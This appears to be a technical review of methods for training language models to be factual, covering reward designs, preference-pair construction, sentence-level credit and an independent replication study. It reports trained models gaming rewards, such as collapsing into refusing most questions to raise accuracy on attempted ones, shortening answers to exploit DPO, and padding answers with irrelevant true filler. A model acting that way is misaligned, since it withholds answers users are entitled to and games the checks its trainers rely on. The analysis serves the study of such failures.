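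| Settings | First fifth of training | Middle fifth | Final fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper's, with cold start | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Paper's, without cold start | 7.2% | 33.7% | 96.8% |
| Released code's, with cold start | 0.9% | 85.2% | 98.4% |
| Released code's, without cold start | 65.2% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

They attribute the collapse to the missing cold start and the high learning rate. These settings affect whether the policy finds the refusal strategy, but the reward makes that strategy attractive. In the stable run, the average total reward was about −0.64, although a refusal alone earns +1 from the correctness term. I suspect the cold start made refusals too rare for GRPO to reinforce. If 0.2% of rollouts are refusals, a group of eight contains one only 1.6% of the time.

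A reward can therefore be poorly balanced even if the policy doesn't collapse. A builder can reduce the danger by lowering the threshold. For example, giving refusals 0 instead of +1 would lower KnowRL's threshold to one third. Including more questions that the policy can answer would also help, because GRPO makes refusals less likely on those questions.

*KnowRL* tested the opposite extreme by setting the reward for refusing to −1, the same as for a wrong answer. Refusals rose at first, then fell sharply while wrong answers increased. *KnowRL* calls this reward hacking, but guessing is the best strategy when the threshold is zero. The paper also attributes the early rise in refusals to the penalty for wrong answers. That seems unlikely, since refusals carried the same penalty. Another part of the reward or the training process may be responsible.

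### Binary RAR: no reward for taking the risk

Binary RAR never rewards an answer more than an abstention, so when a policy's answer might be wrong, only the KL penalty keeps it from abstaining.

The KL penalty is weak at the setting used for Qwen3-8B, β = 0.001. Suppose the starting model abstains on a question 1% of the time. Always abstaining on that question would incur a penalty of β · ln(1 / 0.01), or about 0.005, so at the optimum the policy would answer only if it had at least about a 99.5% chance of being right. Real runs stop well short of that optimum. GRPO also doesn't push the policy towards abstaining on a question when all the rollouts are correct, which helps it keep answering questions about the facts it knows best.

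*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports much more selective behaviour than the optimum would suggest. The table's shares of correct answers and abstention rates before training are derived from the paper's other figures.

| Qwen3-8B | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% | 22.3% |
| PopQA, after | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% | 40.2% |
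| GPQA, before | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 49.4% |
| GPQA, after | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% | 60.9% |

After training, the model attempted about half as many PopQA questions. Its correct answers fell only from 20.4% to 18.0% of all questions, whereas skipping questions at random would have cut them to about 10%, so it mostly skipped questions it would have answered wrongly. The unchanged scores on forced guesses, given earlier, also suggest that the model kept its knowledge.

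The smaller Qwen3-4B also made fewer errors, with wrong answers on PopQA falling from 82.2% to 46.6%. But the method needs a starting model that already sometimes answers "I don't know", because GRPO can reinforce only responses the policy generates. The reward also sets no useful threshold, so a builder can't directly choose the balance between errors and abstentions. That balance depends on the KL weight, the starting model's behavior and when training stops. The project's early-stopping rule would not have caught excessive refusals on short questions, because it tracked PopQA and GPQA scores measured with the model forced to answer.

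### Rewarding an accurate statement of confidence

Instead of choosing between answering and abstaining, a model can give an answer and the probability that it is right. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, cite earlier work by Damani and colleagues that adds the Brier score, the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, to a reward for correctness. In its simplest form, with q for the stated confidence and z equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

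reward = z − (q − z)²

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, its average is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q², where p is the probability that the answer is correct and q is the model's stated confidence. This average is highest when q equals p. A model that is right 30% of the time earns 0.09 on average if it states 30% confidence and −0.27 if it states 90%. An answer with accurate confidence earns p² on average, which is never below the 0 that an abstention might get, so the reward does not encourage refusals. The application can then use the stated confidence to decide which answers to show. The correctness term is necessary because, with the Brier score alone, the policy could get the maximum reward by giving an answer that is certain to be false with a confidence of 0.

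In a long answer, every claim needs its own confidence. CURE, a method Liu and Wang published in April 2026, has the model list its claims with a confidence for each before it writes the final text. They found that adding the Brier score to GRPO's reward worked poorly, because different rollouts make different claims. Suppose one rollout makes ten true claims at 80% confidence each, and another makes ten claims at 60%, of which six are true. Their Brier scores (average squared errors) are 0.04 and 0.24, so the first rollout scores better, although only the second is calibrated. Rewarding accuracy and calibration together also led the model to state high confidence in everything.

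CURE trains a model's confidence separately from its claims. It first uses DPO for calibration, with pairs that contain the same claims but different confidences. A larger model, told which claims the evidence supports, corrects the confidences in the preferred version. GRPO then rewards the claims themselves, and the loss excludes the tokens that express confidence. Each true claim adds 0.4 to the reward and each false claim subtracts 0.6, so making a claim raises the expected reward only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true. A rollout that fails checks on format, relevance and consistency gets a reward of −1.

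As written, this formula could reward a policy with low precision for breaking the format. A rollout with twenty claims, half of them true, earns 20 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −2, which is less than it would get for failing the checks.

On biographies, CURE raised the share of correct claims from 45.7% to 65.9%, compared with 47.1% for Chen and colleagues' reward from the last section. Most of the gain came in the calibration stage, presumably because the model could then leave out its less certain claims. The final GRPO stage added only 1.2 points. Calibration got worse on this test, with the average gap between confidence and accuracy growing from 0.124 to 0.189 and the AUROC falling from 0.691 to 0.676. On LongFact, the share of correct claims rose from 74.5% to 90.2% and the AUROC from 0.591 to 0.669, which is still a modest ability to tell true claims from false ones.

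*Only Say What You Know*, from May 2026, teaches a similar skill without a reward. Each step of the model's reasoning is checked with VeriScore and labelled "reliable" if enough of its claims have support. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to remove or tone down whatever came from unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. Training on the labelled reasoning and rewritten answers raised Qwen3-8B's average F1@K from 65.6 to 69.1, and training it to imitate a stronger model on Qwen3-8B's own outputs raised it to 70.6.

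In the same comparison, training the model to abstain from whole answers cut the score to 30.2. Part of that drop comes from the metric, since F1@K is zero for any answer without supported claims, even if abstaining was right. But abstaining from a whole biography because of a few doubtful dates also leaves out the facts the model would have gotten right, so for long answers the decision to abstain has to be made claim by claim.

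### Reporting refusals alongside accuracy

The KnowRL result shows why accuracy on attempted questions is not enough. A report should also give accuracy on all questions and the abstention rate. Subtracting both from 100% gives the share of wrong answers.

Amatya and colleagues report all three for several methods they used to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows results for two of these methods on 1,000 SimpleQA questions. One is FLAME, which trains on pairs of answers ranked partly by factual precision. The other is Chen and colleagues' three-term reward, in a run about a tenth as long as the original. F is the harmonic mean of the two accuracy figures.

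| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy on attempted questions | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 3.4% | 15.4% | 81.2% | 18.1% | 5.7% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 85.1% | 21.5% | 5.6% |
| Three-term reward | 5.2% | 53.4% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 6.6% |

FLAME appears to have improved the model when only attempted questions are counted, but the model answered two fewer questions correctly. The three-term reward has the highest accuracy across all questions and the highest F, but it more than tripled the number of wrong answers. No single column shows both the drop in correct answers with FLAME and the rise in wrong answers with the three-term reward.

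A builder can also test the trained model with abstention forbidden, as *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* does, to see whether its knowledge has changed. If the score on this test stays level while accuracy on attempted questions rises, the model has either become better at choosing what to answer or only become more cautious. Comparing its number of correct answers when abstention is allowed with the number expected if it had refused as many questions at random, as in the PopQA example, helps to show which.

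## Fixed preference pairs, online training and credit for single sentences

A factuality reward can be used to train the policy in two ways. DPO learns from pairs of answers that the builder scored before training, while GRPO scores new answers as the policy writes them. With either method, the builder can give one score to the whole answer or a separate score to each sentence.

### Building the pairs

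Chen and colleagues trained a DPO version of their model for comparison with GRPO. They made the pairs as follows:

1. Sample ten answers to each prompt from the model that is about to be trained.
2. Run VeriScore once on each answer and record its factual precision.
3. Rule out any pair whose precision differs by 0.1 or less, or whose lengths differ by more than 10%.
4. From the pairs that remain, keep the one with the largest gap in precision. The more precise answer is the chosen one.
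5. Drop the prompt if no pair remains, then run DPO for one pass over the data.

The answers should come from the model in training, even if the builder can get better ones elsewhere. In *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the chosen answers were biographies that Llama 2 wrote using retrieved documents, and the rejected answers were biographies it wrote from memory. Training on these pairs lowered the model's FActScore from 39.1% to 23.5%, while training on pairs in which both answers came from memory raised it to 41.6%. Lin and colleagues suspect that the documents contained facts the model didn't know, so DPO taught it to make unfamiliar statements. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found that training with chosen answers written using documents made a model less accurate.

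Training on more varied topics also helps. Gu and colleagues got better results from one question on each of 2,682 topics than from three questions on each of 894. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models only on pairs of biographies, using five preference-learning methods. Most of the methods improved Llama 3's biographies, but accuracy hardly rose on other open-ended questions and fell on short factual ones. Adding about 2,000 pairs that each concerned a single fact raised performance by 3.45% on average.

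A minimum gap of 0.1 gives little protection against a noisy verifier. Suppose all ten answers to a prompt are equally accurate, each contains 25 claims, and the verifier misjudges 15% of claims at random. The measured precision then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, and the best and worst of the ten differ by about 0.22 on average. Real errors are less independent, because the answers repeat many of the same claims, but some pairs will still reflect only the verifier's mistakes.

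A second check can remove many of them. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) keep a pair of summaries only if two cheap metrics agree on which is better. With the recipe above, a builder could check just the two selected answers with another verifier, which would add about a fifth to the scoring cost if both verifiers cost the same.

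### Why the lengths must match

A model can improve its precision by leaving out false statements, so the more precise of two answers is often the shorter one. Suppose one answer has 20 supported claims out of 30 and another has the same 20 out of 24. From this pair, a model trained with DPO can learn that the six missing claims were bad, or that shorter answers are better. The preference for brevity is probably easier to learn, since it applies to every prompt and requires no knowledge of the subject. Chen and colleagues found that models trained with DPO exploited the difference in length and gave much shorter answers. Their length rule excludes this pair because the chosen answer is about 20% shorter.

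Ye and colleagues pair summaries that differ in only a few words, such as the two most likely outputs of the same search. This leaves fewer differences in style for DPO to learn by mistake. They conclude that similar pairs work better if the labels are accurate enough.

Matching lengths does not prevent filler. Chen and colleagues trained their model on selected examples, then applied DPO. During DPO, precision rose from 55.9% to 67.8% and the number of supported claims from 17.5 to 25.7, but the win rate against the original model fell from 51.0% to 37.8%. They had selected the pairs without regard to relevance. A builder could add a rule from FLAME, which discards a pair if its two answers differ too much in helpfulness.

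### FLAME

FLAME (2024) was an early attempt to improve factuality without making a general assistant worse in other ways. It used Llama 2 70B, which is now obsolete. Lin and colleagues had a model sort prompts into those that call for facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig on the moon.

In supervised training, the model learned from its own answers to fact-seeking prompts, to avoid teaching it unfamiliar facts, and from human answers to the other prompts. For DPO, the model rated how well its own answers followed instructions, and these ratings determined which answer in each pair was preferred. Fact-seeking prompts supplied additional pairs, in which the preferred answer had a larger share of claims supported by retrieved evidence.

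| Training | FActScore, biographies | Correct / wrong claims | Win rate against standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, instruction-following pairs only | 42.3% | 24.6 / 35.0 | 50.0% |
| Standard first stage, factuality pairs only | 47.1% | 19.8 / 23.9 | 40.8% |
| FLAME | 47.9% | 25.9 / 28.5 | 51.2% |

FLAME removed 6.5 wrong claims per biography and kept the correct ones, although more than half the claims were still wrong. Sorting prompts improved helpfulness. When Lin and colleagues left supervised training unchanged and added factuality pairs for all prompts, the win rate was 46.8%, compared with 51.7% when they added them only for fact-seeking prompts. Sorting sentences within answers didn't help, apparently because the classifier made too many mistakes.

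### F-DPO corrects human preferences

Many builders have a large collection of human preference pairs, some of which favour the less accurate answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes F-DPO, a method that corrects such pairs before training. If a rater preferred a confident answer naming Sydney as Australia's capital to a plain "Canberra", F-DPO swaps the labels. It keeps them as they are if both answers are factual or both contain errors.

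F-DPO also changes the loss for pairs in which only the chosen answer is factual:

loss = −log σ(β · (m − λ · d))

Here m measures, on a log scale, how much more the policy favours the chosen answer over the rejected one than the starting model did. The value of d is 1 for a pair with one factual and one non-factual answer, and 0 for any other pair. With d = 0, this is ordinary DPO.

Chaduvula and colleagues set λ to 100, a very strong setting. If β is 0.1, a common value, ordinary DPO starts with a push of 0.5 on each pair, which falls to 0.05 by the time m reaches 30. With the extra term, the push stays near 1 over the same range. Training therefore keeps separating the two answers long after the push from ordinary DPO would have become small, which could also carry the policy further from its starting model.

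The researchers began with about 80,000 pairs from the Skywork collection. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer as factual or not, and a language model wrote extra false answers by inserting plausible errors into true ones. The final set had 45,000 pairs. Labelling both answers in every original pair takes about 160,000 calls to GPT-4o-mini, and the method as described uses no searches.

The hallucination rate in this study is the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 42.4% to 30.2% with ordinary DPO and to 8.4% with F-DPO. Ordinary DPO raised the rate in five of the seven models tested. F-DPO lowered it in six but raised it from 9.8% to 11.6% in Gemma-2-2B.

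The main weakness is that GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results. If it makes the same factual error in both roles, F-DPO can swap a correct preference for an incorrect one, and the evaluation will score the result as an improvement. The gains on TruthfulQA are better evidence because that benchmark has its own reference answers. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on one of the TruthfulQA multiple-choice tests rose from 50.0% to 58.5%.

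### What fresh rollouts add

Fixed pairs show the mistakes a model made before training. As the policy changes, it stops making some of them and starts making others that the pairs don't cover. Online training scores the new mistakes as they appear. In Chen and colleagues' GRPO run, both the reasoning and the answers became much longer early on, so the policy was soon writing text unlike its original samples.

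*FactAlign* falls between fixed preference pairs and online training. It samples and scores a batch of answers, trains on them once, then repeats this with new prompts and the updated model. Gemma-2B's F1@100 was 77.1 after one round and 86.5 after three. Extra passes over the same data made the results worse, which suggests that sampling new answers matters. But precision rose by only about one point between the first and third rounds, so most of the later gain came from longer answers with more claims.

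Chen and colleagues' main GRPO model is about as precise as their DPO model and has a much higher win rate, but much of the difference in win rate comes from the relevance term in its reward. The version trained with GRPO on precision alone is a fairer comparison. It beats DPO by 1.9 points of precision, 4.3 supported claims and 5.7 points of win rate. The next section covers a comparison in which fixed pairs and online training perform about equally well.

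After scoring the pairs, Chen and colleagues needed 16 GPUs for DPO, compared with 72 for the online run and its verifier. Fixed pairs are also easier to inspect on a first attempt. If the trained model makes errors that the pairs don't contain, the next step can be a second round of sampling, which takes fewer resources than a full online system.

### Mixing factuality with helpfulness

A developer who also wants a useful assistant has to combine the factuality score with a helpfulness score. The simplest way is to choose which score applies by the type of prompt, as FLAME does, so that the model isn't penalized for inventing events when asked for a story. This requires a reliable way to classify prompts. Chen and colleagues tried to pick fact-seeking questions out of real user prompts, found the results noisy, and had Llama 4 write new prompts instead.

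FactAlign mixes whole datasets of factuality and general preference data. After one round of training, the mixture gave an F1@100 of 77.1, compared with 68.9 for general data alone and 61.3 for factuality data alone. The last score is slightly below the starting model's 61.7, which FactAlign attributes to repetitive answers. When Amatya and colleagues retrained the same small model without general data, its score also fell, by 2.6 points, but repetition became less common.

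When both scores apply to a prompt, the builder can add them, multiply them, or set a minimum for one and maximise the other. This choice can change which answer ranks first, as three hypothetical answers show.

| Precision | Helpfulness | Average of the two | Product | Precision, if helpfulness is at least 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.36 | Excluded |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
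| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

A weighted sum is easy to adjust and gives some credit for any improvement, but it lets a pleasing style make up for errors. In the table, the least accurate answer ties for first place. Lin and colleagues tried a sum in which 20 points of precision were worth one point on a five-point helpfulness scale. The sum gave a FActScore of 45.1% and a win rate of 50.1%, compared with 44.9% and 51.7% for separate pairs for the two qualities. Neither difference is large enough to favour one method.

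Multiplying the two scores gives no reward to an answer that scores zero on either quality, however well it does on the other. It also gives the most credit for improving the lower score. But it makes the helpfulness judge's mistakes more harmful.

A minimum, or constraint, suits a quality that only has to be good enough. FLAME limits the difference in helpfulness between the two answers in a pair to half a point. In online training, an answer could earn its factuality reward only if its helpfulness passed a threshold. This doesn't reward the policy for being more helpful than the threshold requires, and if few answers reach the threshold at the start, the policy has little to learn from. A constraint is the most direct way to express the aim when the assistant's original answers are already helpful enough.

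### One score for 25 claims

A score for a whole answer also rewards or punishes sentences that don't deserve it. If the chosen answer in a DPO pair has 20 supported claims out of 25 and the rejected one has 15, DPO makes all 25 claims in the chosen answer more likely and all 25 in the rejected one less likely. That is the wrong direction for 20 of the 50 claims, namely the 5 unsupported ones in the chosen answer and the 15 supported ones in the rejected answer.

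Ordinary DPO still improves factuality because true claims appear more often in chosen answers, so these errors partly cancel over many pairs. In this pair, however, correct updates outnumber wrong ones by only five for supported claims and five for unsupported ones. GRPO has the same problem because it gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

Several methods assign credit more narrowly. A three-sentence answer shows the differences:

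> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She won two Nobel Prizes. She taught at Oxford.

The first two sentences are true and the last is false.

### Mask-DPO

Gu and colleagues leave the misleading sentences out of the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β · M_chosen − β · M_rejected)

M_chosen is the sum of log(π / π_ref) over the correct sentences of the chosen answer, and M_rejected is the same sum over the wrong sentences of the rejected answer. If the Curie answer is chosen, training makes its first two sentences more likely and does not use the Oxford sentence. If it is rejected, training makes only the Oxford sentence less likely.

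DPO with masking raised the share of Llama-3.1-8B's sentences that were correct from 49.2% to 77.5% on 177 test questions, compared with 68.4% for ordinary DPO on the same data. These scores came from ANAH-v2, which was also the labelling model. Measured with FActScore, the gain over ordinary DPO was only 2.1 points, down from 9.1 with ANAH-v2. In biographies, wrong claims per answer fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct claims also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2.

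Mask-DPO needs a verdict on every sentence of every sampled answer. VeriScore extracts claims one sentence at a time, so a builder who already runs it has most of this information and can create the mask without extra searches or verification calls.

### FactAlign's sentence-level loss

FactAlign uses a method called KTO, which needs only a good or bad label for each text and no pairs. Its loss for a sentence, leaving out a constant weight, is

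good sentence: 1 − σ(β · (q − z))

bad sentence: 1 − σ(β · (z − q))

Here q is log(π / π_ref) for the sentence, given the text before it, and z is the policy's average drift from its starting model. A sentence counts as good only if all its claims have support. FactAlign adds this sentence-level loss, with a weight of 2, to a KTO loss for the whole answer. The answer counts as good if its F1@100 is above 0.75.

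For the Curie answer, the sentence loss makes the first two sentences more likely and the last, which contains an error, less likely. The other part of the loss discourages short answers. This answer is so short that its F1@100 is only about 0.04, so that part makes all three sentences less likely.

Without the sentence loss, Gemma-2B's F1@100 after one round was 73.1 instead of 77.1, and its precision was 73.3% instead of 78.4%. The sentence loss sometimes made training unstable. It needs no labels beyond the claim verdicts GPT-3.5 had already produced for the whole-answer score.

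Amatya and colleagues tested the released model based on Llama 3 8B and confirmed an improvement, though a smaller one than the original paper reported. F1@100 rose by 2.7 points instead of 7.3, and unsupported claims fell by 19%. The answers in their test were much shorter, at about 46 claims instead of more than 120, so the two F1@100 gains aren't strictly comparable.

Labels for whole sentences can still be too coarse. If a sentence contains four true claims and one false one, FactAlign discourages all five.

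### Step-wise credit for reasoning models

Reasoning models usually get a reward only for the final answer, so a false step in the reasoning can earn credit if the answer is right. Li and Ng (2025) argue in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* that this kind of training increases hallucination through high-variance gradients, randomness caused by entropy, and spurious local optima.

The terms describe problems that arise when correct answers are rare. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight is right, perhaps by luck. GRPO gives it an advantage of about +2.6, which also applies to every false step in its reasoning, so the direction of training depends heavily on a few samples. The policy has to keep its output varied (high entropy) to find correct answers at all, but this also makes its guesses about facts vary. If it settles on the same wrong answer every time, all the rewards are equal and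 GRPO provides no signal to correct it.

Later results from *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) fit the diagnosis. *FARCA* trained two 3-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, with GRPO on mathematics alone. Qwen's average score on four hallucination tests fell from 17.9 to 9.7, and Llama's from 13.5 to 7.4. Unlike the comparison of DeepSeek and Qwen models in the first section, this one compares each model before and after training. It supports the idea that training on mathematics can damage factuality, at least in small models.

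Li and Ng's remedy, FSPO, checks each reasoning step against evidence supplied with the question and adjusts the advantage of the tokens in that step. If the Curie sentences were reasoning steps in a rollout with a bad final answer, FSPO would penalize the two true ones less than GRPO would. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* reports that FSPO did better than GRPO on the mathematics test MATH-500 and the hallucination test HaluEval-QA, even when GRPO had a factuality reward for the whole response. Accuracy on MATH-500 stayed about the same with 1,000 to 4,000 factual training questions but dropped with 8,000.

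The method adds one verification per reasoning step. The evidence comes with the training questions, so it needs no searches, but it can't be applied directly to open-ended prompts.

Xie and colleagues could not reproduce FSPO's advantage over GRPO. In their rerun, FSPO scored lower on seven of eight hallucination results, and Qwen scored 36.2% on MATH-500 with FSPO and 53.2% with GRPO. The benefit may therefore depend on the set-up, but the rerun doesn't refute the original result, because they were testing a competing method and used different models.

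### FARCA traces verdicts to tokens

FARCA, from August 2026, works with single claims and gives less weight to verdicts that look unreliable. GPT-4o splits the reasoning into claims and marks the words from which each claim came. A small verifier then gives the probability h that the evidence supports the claim, which FARCA converts into a score from −1 to 1:

r = 2h − 1

To judge whether the verdict is reliable, FARCA removes the most relevant sentence from the evidence and runs the verifier again. If the score barely changes, the first verdict probably didn't rest on that sentence. With D for the size of the change in r, the weight is

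w = σ((D − 0.16) / 0.2)

and the tokens that express the claim get the advantage

(1 − w) · A + w · r · |A|

where A is the ordinary GRPO advantage of the whole rollout. Tokens that belong to several claims get the average, and tokens that belong to none keep A. The same weighted scores also enter the reward for the rollout.

Xie and colleagues tested the idea behind the weights on human-labelled claims. Each of three verifiers was more accurate on claims whose scores changed more when the key sentence was missing.

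Suppose the Curie answer is worse than the others in its group, with an advantage of −1. The verifier scores in the table are invented.

| Sentence | h, then h without the key evidence | w | GRPO | FARCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Warsaw | 0.95, then 0.25 | 1.00 | −1 | +0.90 |
| Two Nobel Prizes | 0.90, then 0.85 | 0.43 | −1 | −0.23 |
| Taught at Oxford | 0.10, then 0.40 | 0.90 | −1 | −0.82 |

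The first sentence now gets credit even though the rest of the answer is poor. The second is also true, but its score hardly depends on the key evidence, so FARCA only reduces its blame. That could be a mistake, because if two passages both mention the prizes, removing one barely changes the score, and a well-supported claim gets a low weight.

Invented details are a more serious problem. If the evidence doesn't mention where Curie taught, removing the Oxford sentence doesn't change the score. Suppose h is 0.05 both times, so that w is 0.31. In a good rollout with an advantage of +1, the sentence would still get +0.41, and training would make it more likely. FARCA treats a lack of evidence much like an unreliable verdict.

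On the four hallucination tests, FARCA raised Qwen's average to 25.4, compared with 23.2 for GRPO trained on the same questions. Spreading each verdict over the whole sentence lowered the average to 24.4, as did treating every verdict as fully reliable. None of the tests counts claims in long answers, where credit for single claims should matter most.

FARCA also scored 63.2% on MATH-500, ten points above GRPO, although it uses standard GRPO to train on mathematics problems. The method does not obviously explain this gain, so the runs may have differed in some other way.

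Of these methods, FARCA costs the most for labeling because it assigns credit to each claim. If GPT-4o handles one sentence per call, a response with 14 sentences and 23 claims needs up to 14 calls and 46 passes through the small verifier. Xie and colleagues trained on 2,000 factual questions with six rollouts each, or 12,000 responses, and took the evidence from Wikipedia passages supplied with the questions. For open-ended prompts, a builder would also have to pay for searches.

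## Testing whether a trained model is more factual

Most of the gains reported so far were measured by the researchers who designed the method, who also chose the starting model, the test prompts and the verifier. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent comparison of several methods. They rebuilt FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH and the three-term reward of Chen and colleagues, and repeated each experiment in its original set-up. They then used each method to train the same starting model and ran the same tests on every version. They did not fully reproduce any method's published results, and no method clearly beat the starting model on the shared tests.

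### Repeating the original experiments

The table compares some published results with the repeats.

| Method and measure | Published | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, lead over standard training in FActScore | 5.6 points | 2.6 points |
| FLAME, win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign on Gemma-2B, change in F1@100 | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| Three-term reward, change in biography precision | +21.2 points | +1.1 points |
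| Three-term reward, change in supported claims per biography | +4.5 | −1.2 |
| FAITH, precision added by reinforcement learning | 1.20 points | 0.33 points |

When Amatya and colleagues repeated the experiment, FLAME still improved factuality, but by about half as much as in the original paper. They also confirmed the problem FLAME was meant to solve, as ordinary preference training lowered FActScore by 2.3 points, close to the original 2.4. However, they did not reproduce the finding that FLAME leaves helpfulness intact. They had to replace the original reward models, which were never public, and the GPT-4 version that judged the answers, which OpenAI has retired. Either change could have affected the win rate.

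FactAlign's loss came from a run without general preference data, but its released model improved on its starting model. KnowRL's published rise also reappeared, but only because the model refused most questions.

Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five groups about differences between the papers and the released materials. Only FAITH's developers had replied when the study appeared. They supplied missing training data and confirmed that they had lost a configuration file. None of the groups seems to have published a response.

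### FAITH and its unused refusals

*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a method designed for questions with short answers, gives the model a description of its own knowledge. The researchers sample six answers to each training question. They count the answer as known if at least one of the six is correct, and the model as "honest" if all six mean the same thing. If the question asks for the capital of Australia, five replies of "Canberra" and one of "Sydney" would make the answer known but the model not honest. Six replies of "Sydney" would make the answer unknown but the model honest, so a confident error counts as honest.

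The prompt then includes this knowledge state in words. When the system answers new questions, a separate model predicts the state, and another model corrects the answer using Wikipedia passages. For training with PPO, the reward is

reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, plus u

where u is +2, +1, −1 or −2, depending on the question's knowledge state. Every answer to a question has the same u, so this term cannot make one answer preferable to another. A refusal also earns no more than a wrong answer, which puts the confidence threshold for answering at zero. The supervised stage uses the correct answer as its target even for questions the model doesn't know.

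The results of the repeat experiment fit this reading of the formula. The trained model refused at most 0.03% of questions, although the state predictor had marked 17% to 56% of them as unknown, depending on the dataset. The published formula contains no reward for appropriate refusals, although Amatya and colleagues describe FAITH as rewarding them.

Most of the published gain came before reinforcement learning. After ordinary supervised training, Llama 3 8B averaged 61.5% precision on three sets of questions. Adding knowledge states raised this to 72.3%, PPO raised it to 73.8%, and the Wikipedia step raised it to 74.3%. Precision here means the share of known questions the model answered correctly, so it doesn't count errors on unknown ones.

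The repeat left out the Wikipedia step because the training data for that step arrived too late. It therefore tests the reward's contribution more directly than it tests the whole system.

### Five methods on one model

For the shared comparison, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method. They used 495 biography prompts, 253 other requests for factual answers, 1,000 SimpleQA questions and the 817 questions in TruthfulQA. The table shows the biography results and the share of TruthfulQA questions answered correctly. With the relevance filter, a claim counts only if it is supported and addresses the prompt.

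| Training | Claims per biography | Precision | Precision, relevance filter | F1@20, relevance filter | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 | 40.3% |
| Three-term reward | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 | 23.1% |
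| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 | 17.0% |

Only two improvements over the untrained model were statistically significant. One was FAITH's higher precision after relevance filtering, which is an artefact of very short answers. Its average biography shrank from 274 words to three during supervised training and stayed at that length. FAITH was built for short questions, so this result is weak evidence about how it performs on its own task, although its developers present it as a general method for factuality.

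The other was a gain of 0.017 in relevance-filtered F1 for the three-term reward. Even this gain depends on K, the number of supported claims needed for full recall. Amatya and colleagues set K at 20, the median for an earlier group of models. Adding the final version of the three-term model to the group raised the median to 23, and with K at 23 the gain was no longer significant.

In the comparison, online training and training on fixed preference data also gave similar results. With either method, the stage after supervised training changed accuracy on short questions by less than one point and long-answer scores by less than three. Because these changes were so small, they are weak evidence about which method would work better in a longer run.

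### Small adapters and short runs

The tests could detect a difference of 0.017, so they would probably have detected gains as large as the published ones. But the trained models differed from the originals in several ways. Amatya and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. They trained each method only once, so could not measure how much results vary between runs. All the training for the shared comparison took about 140 GPU-hours, which would cost under $400 at the H100 price used earlier.

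The run with the three-term reward lasted 400 steps, about a tenth as long as the original. Its average reward rose from 0.704 over the first 80 steps to 0.718 over the last 80, a tiny change compared with the variation between batches. Because the policy barely learned to increase its reward, the run can't show how the reward affects factuality. The larger claim by Chen and colleagues therefore remains untested by others.

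But the short run doesn't explain every difference. In the original study, supervised training alone raised biography precision from 25.9% to 36.5%. Amatya and colleagues used the same 3,000 released examples for that stage, and precision rose only from 35.1% to 35.3%. The two studies used different lists of people, so their scores aren't comparable, but some of the original gain of more than ten points should have reappeared. The cause could be the training settings, the way the model generated its answers or the prompts, and a longer online run would not show which.

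FLAME's shared test also broke the method's rule that the policy should learn from its own answers to factual questions, because it trained Llama 3.1 on answers written by Llama 2 70B.

The null result is directly relevant to a builder with an 8-billion-parameter model and a few hundred dollars, but it is much weaker evidence about full training of a larger model.

### How the measurement moves the score

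Relevance filtering lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on the other long answers, excluding FAITH's very short ones. Without filtering, irrelevant claims can raise precision. For example, when asked about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, a model trained with the precision term of the three-term reward wrote that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named several famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term, whose maximum is just under 1.

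Amatya and colleagues interpret such answers as reward hacking, but their table only weakly supports the idea that training caused them. In biographies, the filter removed an average of 1.4 supported claims from the untrained model's answers and 1.1 from the answers of the model trained with the three-term reward. On the other long answers, the averages were 4.0 for the untrained model and 4.4 for the trained one. Filler does raise the reward, but the policy had hardly begun to exploit this in such a short run.

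Changing the evidence had a larger effect. When the researchers rechecked the same biography claims against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web results, precision fell by about 20 points for every method that wrote full answers. The untrained model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. The Wikipedia articles supported only about two fifths of the claims that web results had supported.

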